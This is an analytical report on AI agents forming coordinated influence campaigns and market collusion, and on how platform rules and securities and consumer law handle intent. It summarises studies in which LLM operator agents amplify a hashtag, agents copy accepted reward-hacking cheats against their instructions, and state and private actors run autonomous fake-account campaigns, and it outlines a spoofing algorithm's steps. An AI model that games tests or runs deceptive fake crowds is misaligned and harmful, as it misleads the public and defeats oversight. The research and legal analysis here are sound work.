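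Even a well-chosen threshold measures only behavior. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) defines coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) by a deliberate intent to deceive, but detects it by looking for synchronized or similar actions. Coordinated actions don't always qualify as CIB. Mannocci and colleagues recount how teenagers used TikTok in June 2020 to get one another to book seats at Donald Trump's rally in Tulsa and leave them empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as CIB, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and didn't try to mislead Facebook's users.

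### An influence campaign run by ten agents

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025; The Web Conference 2026) simulated a social network modeled on X with 50 AI agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators assigned to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these agents leaned toward the campaign's views and half leaned against them.

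In each of 50 rounds, the agents saw recommended posts and could post, comment, re-share or follow. The researchers ran the simulation three times under each of three conditions:

- Goal only: the operators knew their mission but not which other accounts shared it.
- Known teammates: the operators also knew the names of the other nine.
- Joint planning: every five rounds, the operators reviewed their results and proposed tactics, and a separate agent combined the proposals into a shared strategy.

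| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to other operators | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Similarity of operators' posts (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in the posts operators re-shared (1 = identical) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts with the campaign's hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
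| Ordinary agents' re-shares per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Operator agents that knew who their teammates were amplified one another about as much as those that held planning sessions. One agent logged that it reposted because several teammates had already engaged with the post and another repost might help it reach more people.

It is less clear how much of this coordination was emergent. Orlando and colleagues write that they gave the agents no coordination guidelines in any condition, but in their appendix they describe the prompt for the known-teammates condition as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". If it did, those agents worked together partly because they were told to.

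The goal-only results are better evidence of emergence. Those operators sent 82 percent of their re-shares to one another, although only 9 of the 49 accounts each could have chosen were fellow operators. They probably found one another through content, since an agent looking for posts that favor its candidate will mostly find posts by agents with the same mission. The agents worked out the tactics themselves, but a human planned the campaign and gave all ten the same mission.

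The study also provides the closest evidence on whether a shared model makes unrelated accounts look coordinated. The ordinary agents ran on the same model as the operators, but their posts had a similarity of only about 0.62, while the goal-only operators reached 0.89 without knowing about one another. Sharing a model was not enough to make the posts nearly identical, and the shared mission seems to have mattered more. This suggests that false matches are most likely among businesses that use the same model for the same job, like the three garden centers. The comparison is rough because the operators were all writing about one candidate and one hashtag.

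Better teamwork increased the campaign's influence only modestly. Ordinary agents left about one comment for every three operator posts in all three conditions, and the operators' audience did not become more diverse. The simulated users may react differently from people.

The network had only ten operators, so it had little room to become denser, and three runs per condition can't reliably detect small differences. The researchers later found consistent results with 500 agents, according to *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026). Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, stressed that the study was only a simulation but said such campaigns were "already technically possible".

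### Trading agents that learn to hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), each agent tried to maximize its own profit, and the agents had no common mission. Dou and colleagues built a mathematical model of a market in which a few speculators have private information about an asset's value. They then replaced the speculators with Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, and had them trade repeatedly. Q-learning estimates how much each possible action earns and increasingly favors the actions with the highest estimates.

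Suppose two traders know a $10 share is worth $11. If each rushes to buy 1,000 shares, they push the average price up to $10.90 and make $100 each. If each buys only 500, the average price might be $10.40 and each makes $300. Both earn more by holding back, but each is tempted to buy more while the other holds back. Human traders would normally need an agreement to resist that temptation.

The algorithms learned to hold back without one. Dou and colleagues found that they earned more than they would have in a competitive market "without agreement, communication, or intent". This happened in two ways:

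- **Price triggers.** The algorithms traded cautiously as long as prices suggested that the others were doing the same. If the price moved in a way that suggested someone had traded aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while, which wiped out the gain from breaking ranks. This worked when random trading was limited and enough investors traded without regard to information about the asset's value.
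- **Over-pruning.** Aggressive trading sometimes loses a lot of money through bad luck. The algorithms gave up on it too quickly after such losses and rarely tried it again, so they all ended up trading cautiously.

An algorithm that uses price triggers responds to its rivals' actions, which looks somewhat like a cartel punishing a member that cheats. With over-pruning, the algorithms separately make the same learning mistake without responding to one another. This harms the market as collusion would, because prices reflect less of what the traders know.

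The financial columnist Aaron Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion without agreement or intent is a contradiction, because to collude is to have a secret agreement. His objection to the word is fair and matters legally, but it doesn't refute the finding that the algorithms made excess profits. A stronger reason for caution is that the algorithms were simple learners in a stylized market, so the study can't show how often AI trading agents hold back together on real exchanges.

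### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also come to act alike by copying one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads this way. The agents had to solve programming problems that each had one faulty test, so no correct solution could pass every test. An agent could report the fault or, against its instructions, cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

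When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. When agents could see a record of their teammates' work, 94 percent cheated if it showed a cheat that the system had accepted, and 4 percent cheated if it showed only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82 percent copied one the system had marked as accepted.

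To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. All the agents followed the rule on a second problem, so the cheating didn't last in this setting.

The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model in the study was more likely to cheat after seeing one.

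Vaid studied only programming and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show that agents would copy deception on social media. But many businesses could create similar conditions. Suppose a retailer's agents share a log of which posts led to sales. If one agent invents a satisfied customer and the log records a success, the other agents have an example to copy and a sign that it is acceptable. They could then all start inventing customers without being asked. Every agent that cheated in Vaid's first experiment wrote its own code, so the retailer's agents might also word their posts differently, which would make the pattern harder to detect.

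### Malicious AI swarms

An operator could use these abilities deliberately. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

1. keeps lasting identities and memory
2. works toward shared objectives while varying its tone and content
3. adapts in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses
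4. needs little human oversight
5. can operate on several platforms

Older CIB networks relied on repetition, manual scheduling and fixed scripts, which made them easier to detect. Agents in a swarm can write differently from one another, post at irregular times and still push the same story. An operator might also give a swarm only general direction and let the agents adapt locally, and then investigators may find no detailed orders to trace.

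None of the five features involves deception or harm. An airline's customer service agents could remember past conversations, work toward the same goals, adapt to each customer, run with little supervision and appear on several platforms. Only the word "malicious" excludes them from the definition, and Schroeder and colleagues don't offer a test for malice. They acknowledge that malicious coordination is hard to distinguish from genuine grassroots activity, and that openly disclosed AI tools could help more people take part in politics.

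Schroeder and colleagues also present the harms to democracy as conditional. Cheap automation doesn't guarantee influence. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove some of the limits of such human-run campaigns. This is plausible, but the 2016 evidence is not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

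### What people have seen outside the laboratory

Some apparent cases of emergent coordination are directed by a person. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, four accounts wrote 32.4 percent of the site's 405,707 comments. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced all four, partly through the timing of their comments, to a single human controller running an ordinary bot farm.

Other cases seem to involve real influence between agents. *Flag Game* (2026) reports that an independent investigation of a coordinated cyberattack by AI agents found that a key driver was unintended social interaction among the agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Investigators of such incidents can't control what each agent sees or easily repeat the events, so they have difficulty establishing exactly what caused the behavior.

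According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, some agents seem to have picked up unwanted behavior from a message board, but the strength of this effect is unclear. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged behavior they had begun on their own.

The agents in these incidents were working on technical tasks or talking to other agents. The incidents don't show that separately owned agents have spontaneously formed an influence campaign aimed at people. As of August 2026, Meta had not seen influence operators extensively use agents that plan and act on their own.

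### Why the legal definitions struggle

Rules that require an agreement or a shared plan don't cover emergent coordination among agents with different owners. If three firms' trading agents learn to trade less aggressively, the firms haven't agreed to anything. US antitrust law generally requires an agreement before parallel behavior counts as price-fixing. Meta's policy on coordinated inauthentic behavior has a similar gap, because separately owned agents are not under the same control.

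Rules based on effects don't require proof of an agreement, but they also have gaps. The EU bans trades that send misleading signals, even if the trader didn't intend them to. That ban is hard to apply to agents that profit by trading less, because not placing an order doesn't send an obvious signal.

Definitions based on patterns have the opposite weakness, because they also cover accounts that are similar for innocent reasons. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's definition of CIB requires a shared goal, but outside researchers usually have to infer the goal from behavior, so they could easily conclude that the three garden centers were running a joint campaign.

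A platform can reduce this risk by treating a cluster as a reason to investigate whether the accounts share payment details or logins, and whether they are honest about who runs them. The garden centers would pass both checks. Fifty shops would also pass if their truthfully labeled agents had each learned that liking the others' posts brings likes in return. Their posts would look more popular than they were, although no shop had planned it. X bans coordinating with others to exchange engagement, but its rules don't explain whether agents can break that ban through learned behavior, without any agreement between their owners.

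## Whose intent counts when an agent acts on its own?

Most rules against fake crowds and fake trades depend on what someone meant to do, but an AI agent can produce the forbidden result when nobody intended it. Because the rules require different degrees of intent, the same accident can violate one rule but not another.

### The wording of each rule

Meta defines inauthentic behavior by its goal, and liability under Section 9(a) of the Securities Exchange Act depends on the trader's purpose.

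| Rule | Words on the mental element | Least that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's policy | "with the goal of deceiving Meta or our community" | A deceptive goal, as Meta judges it |
| Section 9(a)(1), wash sales and matched orders | "For the purpose of creating a false or misleading appearance of active trading" | That purpose, plus scienter |
| Section 9(a)(2), trading to draw in others | "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale of such security by others" | That purpose |
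| Rule 10b-5, securities fraud | None in the rule; the Supreme Court requires "intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud" | Usually recklessness |
| California's bot law | "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity" | That intent |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, trades | "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" | Arguably nothing beyond the effect |
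| EU Market Abuse Regulation, false information | "knew, or ought to have known" | Negligence |

Meta's policy requires common control, so presumably the goal that counts belongs to the people in control, though the policy doesn't say so. Meta's staff infer that goal from what the accounts do and don't have to prove it in court, so an operator whose agents have posed as fifty different diners will struggle to persuade them that it was an accident.

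Section 9(a)(1) is much harder to satisfy. According to Rahman Ravelli, a regulator must prove a wash sale or matched orders, scienter, and the purpose of creating a false appearance of trading. An operator who doesn't know that two agents are trading with each other lacks that purpose, and also lacks the knowledge of the opposite order that the ban on matched orders requires.

Under the European Union's regulation, an agent's misleading trades can be violations regardless of what the company knew. If the agent spreads a false rumor about a stock, however, the company must have known or had reason to know that the rumor was false. The regulation also covers individuals who "participate in the decision" to act for a company. When an agent picks the trade itself, there may be no such individual, and only the company would face a penalty.

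Scholars disagree about whether EU regulators must prove intent to impose administrative sanctions for market manipulation. Annunziata (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Abuse Regulation*, explains that the legal definition doesn't mention intent and that national practice varies. The EFTA Court (2020), which interprets European market rules for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, advised a Norwegian court in a case about alleged manipulation of the Oslo bond market. Hansen (2020), in *EFTA Court rules on market manipulation after MAD*, read the opinion as emphasizing the effect of a trade. Annunziata agrees that the opinion seems to make proof of intent unnecessary but finds it unclear, and the court was interpreting an older directive.

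The law is more settled in criminal cases. A separate directive, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 5 Market manipulation* (2014), requires EU countries to make market manipulation a crime "at least in serious cases and when committed intentionally".

### How prosecutors proved intent behind Coscia's software

Traders seldom admit that they meant to mislead the market, so prosecutors look for intent in the software they ordered. The best-known example is the Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), in which a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a futures trader for spoofing, or placing orders with the intent to cancel them. Coscia had commissioned two programs and used them for about ten weeks in 2011. In one round of copper trading, the software:

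1. offered five contracts for sale just above the market price
2. placed large buy orders at rising prices, so that demand seemed to be growing
3. sold the five contracts at the higher price
4. offered 184 contracts for sale, so that supply seemed plentiful
5. bought five contracts back one price step lower and canceled the large orders

Each round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia's software repeated it tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders and earning $1.4 million.

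The cancellations alone didn't prove a crime. Coscia's lawyers pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders. Prosecutors had to show that Coscia already intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them, and they relied on two kinds of evidence.

The first was the design of the programs. Jeremiah Park, who wrote them, testified that Coscia wanted them to act like a "decoy" and to "pump" the market. The programs limited the chance that anyone would accept the large orders by canceling them after a few milliseconds, when any part of them was filled, or when the small order was completely filled.

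The trading records matched that design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36 percent of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08 percent of the large ones. Fewer than 1 percent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 percent of those from other high-frequency traders.

Coscia argued that the orders were real because anyone could have accepted them. When regulators asked why the program protected only the large orders, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." The jury convicted him on every count, and he received a three-year sentence. The appeals judges distinguished his orders from a stop-loss order, which a trader wants to carry out if the price reaches a certain level. They wrote that the evidence taken together was enough to prove his intent, though no single piece was.

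The same court has since confirmed that prosecutors can charge spoofing as fraud. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*, the court rejected an appeal in August 2025 by three former JPMorgan traders who argued that their orders hadn't misrepresented an essential part of the bargain.

Prosecutors could use the same approach against an operator whose instructions to an AI agent describe the deception. If a hotel chain's prompt tells agents to pose as guests and to delete the profile when anyone asks for a booking number, the prompt serves the same purpose as Park's testimony. The approach works only if a person chose the deceptive design.

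### When the operator asked for something lawful

Suppose a restaurant chain tells an agent to increase engagement with its posts. The agent tries several approaches, finds that comments that appear to come from diners get the most replies, and invents fifty diners to post them. Or suppose a trading firm tells two agents to make money, and one learns that a burst of trading attracts buyers, so it starts trading back and forth with the other.

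Neither operator wrote an instruction like Coscia's. The strategy came from a model's training and experience, and nobody can list its rules the way Park listed the three conditions for canceling. Annunziata argues that EU law covers firms that deliberately use an algorithm to manipulate the market and firms that design one carelessly, as Knight Capital did in 2012, when a faulty trading system cost it about $440 million. But he argues that the law is mostly insufficient when an agent develops a manipulative strategy without human intent.

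An operator can still acquire intent later. If managers read the agent's logs, see the invented diners and leave the agent running, a court could infer that they now want the deception to continue. An intent rule therefore gives operators a bad incentive not to read the logs. US courts reduce this incentive by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the operator already suspected what was happening.

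The restaurant case is easier under consumer law, because a business that writes false testimonials can break the US rule on them without knowing they are false. The chain would break the rule, assuming that a business "writes" what its agent writes.

### Treating the agent like an employee

Employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. US courts also attribute an employee's intent to the company. If a marketing assistant had invented the fifty diners to please a manager, the restaurant chain couldn't avoid liability by saying the manager had asked only for engagement.

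The comparison to an employee fits an AI agent's acts but not its state of mind. An employee who invents diners intends to deceive, and the law attributes that intent to the employer. An agent may have no intent to attribute. A company could therefore reduce its liability by replacing the employee with an agent, unless the law treats the agent as if it had intended the result.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors to help courts decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule, without making the system a legal person. This would close the gap in section 9(a), but it would also mean convicting or fining someone based on a purpose that no human had. That is easier to accept in a civil case than in a criminal one.

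Courts and legislators have already rejected the simplest defense available to companies, that an AI agent is responsible for its own actions. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02.

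The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) analyzes a bill to ban the defense that an AI system caused harm autonomously. Since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, California has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising that defense. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* still lets them present evidence about causation and foreseeability.

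The California law stops an operator from blaming the AI, but it is of limited use against fake crowds. A plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim, and where one of those elements is intent, the law doesn't prevent the operator from denying that intent.

X has a simpler rule for its own platform, under which users are "ultimately responsible for third-party applications" that they allow to use their accounts. A shop that hires an outside company's agent therefore can't blame the company if the agent breaks X's automation rules. This is harsh on the shop, but the shop chose the supplier, and X has no practical way to work out who was at fault. The usual penalty is also a restricted or suspended account rather than a conviction.

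### Judging the operator by foreseeable risk

The legal scholars Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should stop looking for intent in AI programs. They recommend two alternatives:

- presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does
- hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care, even where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human

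They argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. They would also divide responsibility along the supply chain, so that the company that trained the model, the one that adapted it and the one that offers it as a service would each owe the care that suits its role.

For the restaurant chain, the question would be whether a reasonable operator would have expected the agent to invent diners, which depends on what operators know at the time. Vaid's experiments, in which most agents copied a cheat that a system had accepted, make it harder to call such behavior a surprise, especially if the chain rewarded its agents for engagement and never checked how they got it.

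Foreseeability is less helpful when many agents interact. A trading firm may have tested each agent alone and found nothing wrong. Whether it should also have tested them together depends on industry custom, and there isn't much custom yet for AI agents on social media.

Ayres and Balkin also address the concern that this standard would discourage speech. The Supreme Court requires proof of a guilty mind for some speech offenses because people who fear a mistaken prosecution may censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin reply that an AI program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear. They add that listeners' interest in hearing AI speech doesn't justify a test based on the program's state of mind.

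This reply is convincing about the program, but its operator can still fear being sued. A small advocacy group might stop using an agent to answer critics if one invented anecdote could lead to a lawsuit. A reasonable care standard gives the group a defense, but only if it can afford to show what precautions it took.

### Requiring operators to supervise and test

Lawmakers can also require precautions, so that an operator who fails to take them breaks the law. Financial law already does this, for example through FINRA's rule on self-trades and the EU's testing requirements for trading algorithms. Under Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation, anyone who professionally arranges or executes trades must have systems to detect suspicious orders and report them without delay.

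These duties fit the case of the two trading agents, because a regulator could penalize the firm for having no system to catch the trades without deciding what the firm or either agent intended. The duties also give operators a reason to read the logs.

Annunziata points out that firms usually test algorithms in a protected environment that may differ greatly from a real market, and that monitoring may detect a problem only after it has begun. Critics also object that the EU's rules rely heavily on firms to assess themselves. Annunziata suggests stricter requirements for riskier systems, such as certification before use, and exemptions for low-risk ones.

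*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes designing agents to obey the law. Such an agent would refuse to invent diners even if that raised engagement. It would still need to know which rules apply, and vague ones, such as Meta's test of "particularly sophisticated" deception, give it little guidance. Vaid's agents also cheated despite explicit instructions not to, so a rule in the prompt isn't enough by itself.

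Outside finance, few operators have such duties. X requires every bot to be linked to a human-managed account, but that rule doesn't require the human to review what the bot posts.

### Strict liability and the fear of deterring useful agents

Under strict liability, the operator pays for the harm however careful it was. The EU's ban on misleading trades comes close to this if regulators don't have to prove intent. In the US, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a 2023 Senate bill that Congress did not pass, would have dropped the scienter requirement for securities violations involving AI unless the person "took reasonable steps to prevent" them. That exception made the bill closer to a negligence rule in which the operator must prove its own care.

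An example shows how the two standards differ. Suppose a retailer's agents publish 10,000 posts a month, and 20 of them each describe a satisfied customer who doesn't exist. Each of those 20 posts costs shoppers $100 in bad purchases. A $500-a-month filter would stop 18 of them.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the filter | $0 | $500 |
| Harm to shoppers | $2,000 | $200 |
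| Retailer pays under negligence | $2,000 | $500 |
| Retailer pays under strict liability | $2,000 | $700 |

The retailer has good reason to buy the filter under either rule. Shoppers bear the remaining $200 under negligence, but the retailer bears it under strict liability. Strict liability therefore also gives the retailer a reason to use its agents less.

Annunziata is highly skeptical of strict liability for trading algorithms because it could hinder competition, restrict economic freedom and put one technology at a disadvantage. The costs would also be harder for small businesses to bear, which can't inspect the models they buy or spread losses over millions of customers.

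Supporters reply that the harm exists whoever pays for it. According to the California committee's analysis, immunity forces injured people to absorb losses they didn't cause, while liability gives companies a reason to test their products. In the example, if the agents don't bring in enough to cover the $200 of harm, using them isn't worthwhile for society.

The reply holds only if the payment matches the harm. If the FTC imposed its maximum fine of $53,088 for each of the two remaining posts, the retailer would owe more than $106,000 for $200 of harm and might reasonably stop using agents. Existing law reduces this danger by imposing heavier penalties on those who break the rules knowingly or intentionally, as with the FTC's fines for knowing violations and the EU's criminal penalties for intentional manipulation.

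All these approaches assume someone can find the operator. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that corporations, and even rivers with legal rights, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question or replace. AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable person responsible. Rajagopalan argues that making agents legal persons would be neither necessary nor sufficient to solve this, and that the problem is enforcement.

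## Do the definitions hold when a legitimate business runs many agents?

The definitions work fairly well when a business is openly honest or plainly fraudulent, and less well in between. Consider a retailer with 300 stores and five ways in which it or its customers might use AI agents:

- Store accounts: the retailer runs 300 labeled support accounts, one for each store.
- Fake customers: it runs 300 unlabeled personas that praise its products.
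- Planning campaign: it runs 300 labeled accounts that all argue for a local planning measure, which would let it build a warehouse.
- Shared assistant: 300 of its customers use AI assistants from the same vendor, and the assistants file near-identical reviews.
- Treasury agents: the department that invests the retailer's cash runs 20 trading agents, which sometimes trade with one another.

Each labeled account's profile identifies it as AI and names the retailer. The table is based on the assumption that the customers with the shared assistant bought the product and that their reviews are honest.

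| | Store accounts | Fake customers | Planning campaign | Shared assistant | Treasury agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| False origin | No | If they pose as locals | No | No | No |
| False popularity | No | Yes | Possibly | No | Slightly, in trading volume |
| Common control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intent to mislead | No | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
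| Rules the deployment may break | X's account limit, TikTok's ban on bulk automation | Platform rules; US, EU and UK consumer law | X's account limit, TikTok's ban on bulk automation | None | EU Market Abuse Regulation |

### Labeled accounts for 300 stores

The store accounts share an operator, and each profile shows who it is. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy doesn't apply because the accounts don't deceive anyone, and consumer law lets a business speak under its own name.

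The retailer could still lose the accounts on X or TikTok. Like the hotel chain with 200 accounts, it can't be sure whether X's ten-account limit applies. Even if X accepts the number of accounts, AI-generated replies need X's written approval. TikTok's ban on bulk automation also covers honest accounts.

These limits may hurt the retailer less than they seem to, since one national account could answer most questions about any store. Mistaken removal of its accounts would hurt more. Three hundred similar accounts with automated posts can resemble a fake network, and if a platform removes them for that reason, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) may not require it to explain why.

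### 300 invented customers

Every fake customer claims an experience nobody had. This breaks the FTC's 2024 rule on reviews and testimonials and the blacklist in the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It also breaks the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act if the posts count as reviews. If a US court treated one post by each persona as a violation, the maximum fine would be about $15.9 million.

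The fake customers also break platform rules. They may not be sophisticated enough for Meta to call them coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), and TikTok's policy on influence operations doesn't cover them, but both companies have broader rules that do.

As with TikTok's AI avatars, a label wouldn't make an invented experience lawful.

### IntelEye's fake accounts

A company can also run fake accounts and deny that it meant to mislead anyone. In September, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in a New York Times investigation, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents from freely available Chinese models. US officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times such agents had handled every stage of an influence campaign, from opening fake accounts to coordinating their posts. A month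 earlier, Meta had reported that it hadn't seen influence operators make extensive use of autonomous agents.

One of the Israeli groups was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company. Alumni of the spyware firm NSO Group founded it in 2023, according to ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), which carried the Times's text. Its agents used accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X to join discussions of Israel's national election, due on October 27 (Al-Monitor, 2026). Some posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

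Maor Sellek, a co-founder of IntelEye, told the Times that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, but that only about 1,000 were operational. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), the agents commented on posts to boost engagement, and Sellek said they weren't very successful. He denied that the company runs influence campaigns and called the work "defensive research and testing", meant to show how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. A US security official said instead that the agents themselves had created thousands of accounts.

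Posting on both sides of the election fits either explanation. Someone testing whether platforms catch fake accounts has no need to favor a candidate, but some influence campaigns amplify opposing sides to polarize an audience, as the Weizenbaum Institute's *Are we being manipulated?* (2026) explains.

Even if Sellek's explanation is true, it probably isn't a defense under Meta's policy, which covers attempts to deceive Meta as well as its users. An experiment to see whether fake accounts escape detection is an attempt to deceive Meta. The explanation could be a stronger defense under TikTok's policy on influence operations, which requires an attempt to manipulate public debate, but TikTok also bans bulk automation regardless of purpose.

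The research purpose also made no difference to voters who took the comments for the views of other Israelis. The University of Zurich's secret experiment on Reddit users caused a backlash for a similar reason. Max Weiss's experiment with fake comments in Idaho is easier to defend, since he told the agency about it. If a company could excuse a campaign by calling it research, the rules would mean little. Records made before the accounts went live, such as a written plan with an end date, would be much better evidence of a research purpose than an explanation given after someone noticed.

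### 300 labeled voices for one planning measure

The planning campaign can mislead people about how many speakers there are, even though it misleads nobody about who is speaking. Suppose 40 residents comment on a local discussion page, 10 in favor of the warehouse and 30 against. Then each of the retailer's 300 agents adds a comment in favor. The share of comments supporting the warehouse rises from 25 percent to 91 percent, although no resident has changed their mind.

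Readers can see that one company posted 300 of the comments if they open the profiles, but not from the total alone. Manipulation campaigns often try to change people's ideas about what others believe, which the Weizenbaum researchers call "second-order beliefs." Truthfully labeled agents might also change these beliefs if readers notice the amount of support before its source.

Few rules deal directly with a legitimate business that runs many agents. Meta has deleted its general clause on misleading people about popularity. X's ten-account limit and its ban on posting substantially similar content from several accounts would each probably stop the campaign. TikTok's ban on bulk automation would also apply. Article 34(2) of the DSA might require a very large platform to assess the campaign as "automated exploitation", but the Act puts no duty on the retailer.

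Election and consumer law add little. US federal election law concerns federal candidates, so it doesn't reach a local planning measure. If the measure went to a referendum in an EU country, the posts could be political advertising under Regulation 2024/900, which would mainly require naming the sponsor, as the retailer already does. The FTC's rule on testimonials concerns what businesses sell, so it doesn't cover posts arguing for a warehouse. The rule's ban on fake likes and followers might apply if the agents also liked one another's posts, but a regulator would have to show that the retailer was exaggerating its own influence for a commercial purpose.

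The retailer can reply that it has a right to argue for its warehouse and could lawfully put up 300 billboards. But people tend to read 300 comments as support from 300 residents, because each comment normally comes from a different person, and nobody reads billboards that way. The same agents could answer residents' questions in private messages without making the warehouse look more popular than it is.

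*Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (2026) classifies campaigns by whether the public they display is authentic and, separately, by whether the organization behind them is sincere. In this scheme, the retailer is sincere, since it wants the warehouse and gives its real name, but the crowd in the comment thread isn't an authentic public.

### 300 customers with the same assistant

Any method that searches for similar text would flag the customers' reviews as coordinated, yet none of the five elements is present. Each customer is the operator of their own assistant, and the vendor only supplies the software. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) points out that coordination, inauthenticity and harm are separate properties. Researchers have detected coordination well but have had only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic.

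Removing the reviews could mislead shoppers. Suppose the 300 assistant-written reviews of a product average 4.5 stars and 100 other reviews average 3.0. The true average is about 4.1, but if the site deletes the 300 as a suspected fake network, shoppers see 3.0. The site can avoid this mistake by checking each review against its purchase records, which outside researchers don't have.

The case would be more serious if the vendor steered its assistants toward praise in return for money from the retailer. The payment would be an undisclosed connection of the kind the FTC's Endorsement Guides cover, and the vendor would partly control the agents' purpose.

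Or the assistants might invent details, such as a helpful conversation with staff, without the customers noticing. The FTC's rule doesn't make ordinary consumers liable for their reviews, and the retailer didn't write these. A regulator would have to argue that the vendor "wrote" them, or that it knew customers were using its product to deceive. Shoppers could therefore read hundreds of partly false reviews that nobody is clearly responsible for.

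No rule addresses a milder version of the problem. If the assistant tends to turn "it's fine" into "excellent", all 300 reviews share the same error. They still come from 300 real buyers, but they are weaker evidence of quality than reviews written separately.

### 20 trading agents in one treasury

Trades between the treasury agents don't change the retailer's holdings, but they violate section 9(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act only if the retailer meant to create a false appearance of trading.

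FINRA's rule on self-trades, supplementary material .02 to Rule 5210, suits this arrangement best because it separates related algorithms from unrelated ones. Twenty agents make 190 possible pairs. If they all share one supervisor and one set of risk limits, FINRA would probably presume that all 190 pairs are related. If four separate units each run five agents, with their own strategies and effective controls, only 40 pairs fall within a unit. To reduce the number of related pairs, a firm must separate how it supervises its agents, not just rename them.

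FINRA's rule binds its member brokers, though, and a retailer isn't one. Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation does apply to the retailer, but it has no similar exemption for independent strategies. Article 12 also may not require intent, so an honest treasury could face greater legal risk in the EU. The treasury could avoid most of that risk by matching its agents' orders internally before sending any to the market.

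The nearest equivalent on social media is X's requirement that each of a user's accounts have its own purpose. The store accounts would meet this requirement because each serves a different store, but the planning accounts would not because they all argue for the same position. X also limits users to ten accounts, which could rule out both fleets.

### Keeping deception as the test

One response to these cases is to keep the definitions as they are and ask whether an operator deceives people. This handles the store accounts and the fake customers correctly, and it lets an honest business grow without justifying its size. Investigators can also often check a false claim without judging anyone's politics. The fake think tank in Meta's August report, the International Burke Institute, claimed that its experts included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI reviewed 36 articles that the institute's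 website linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

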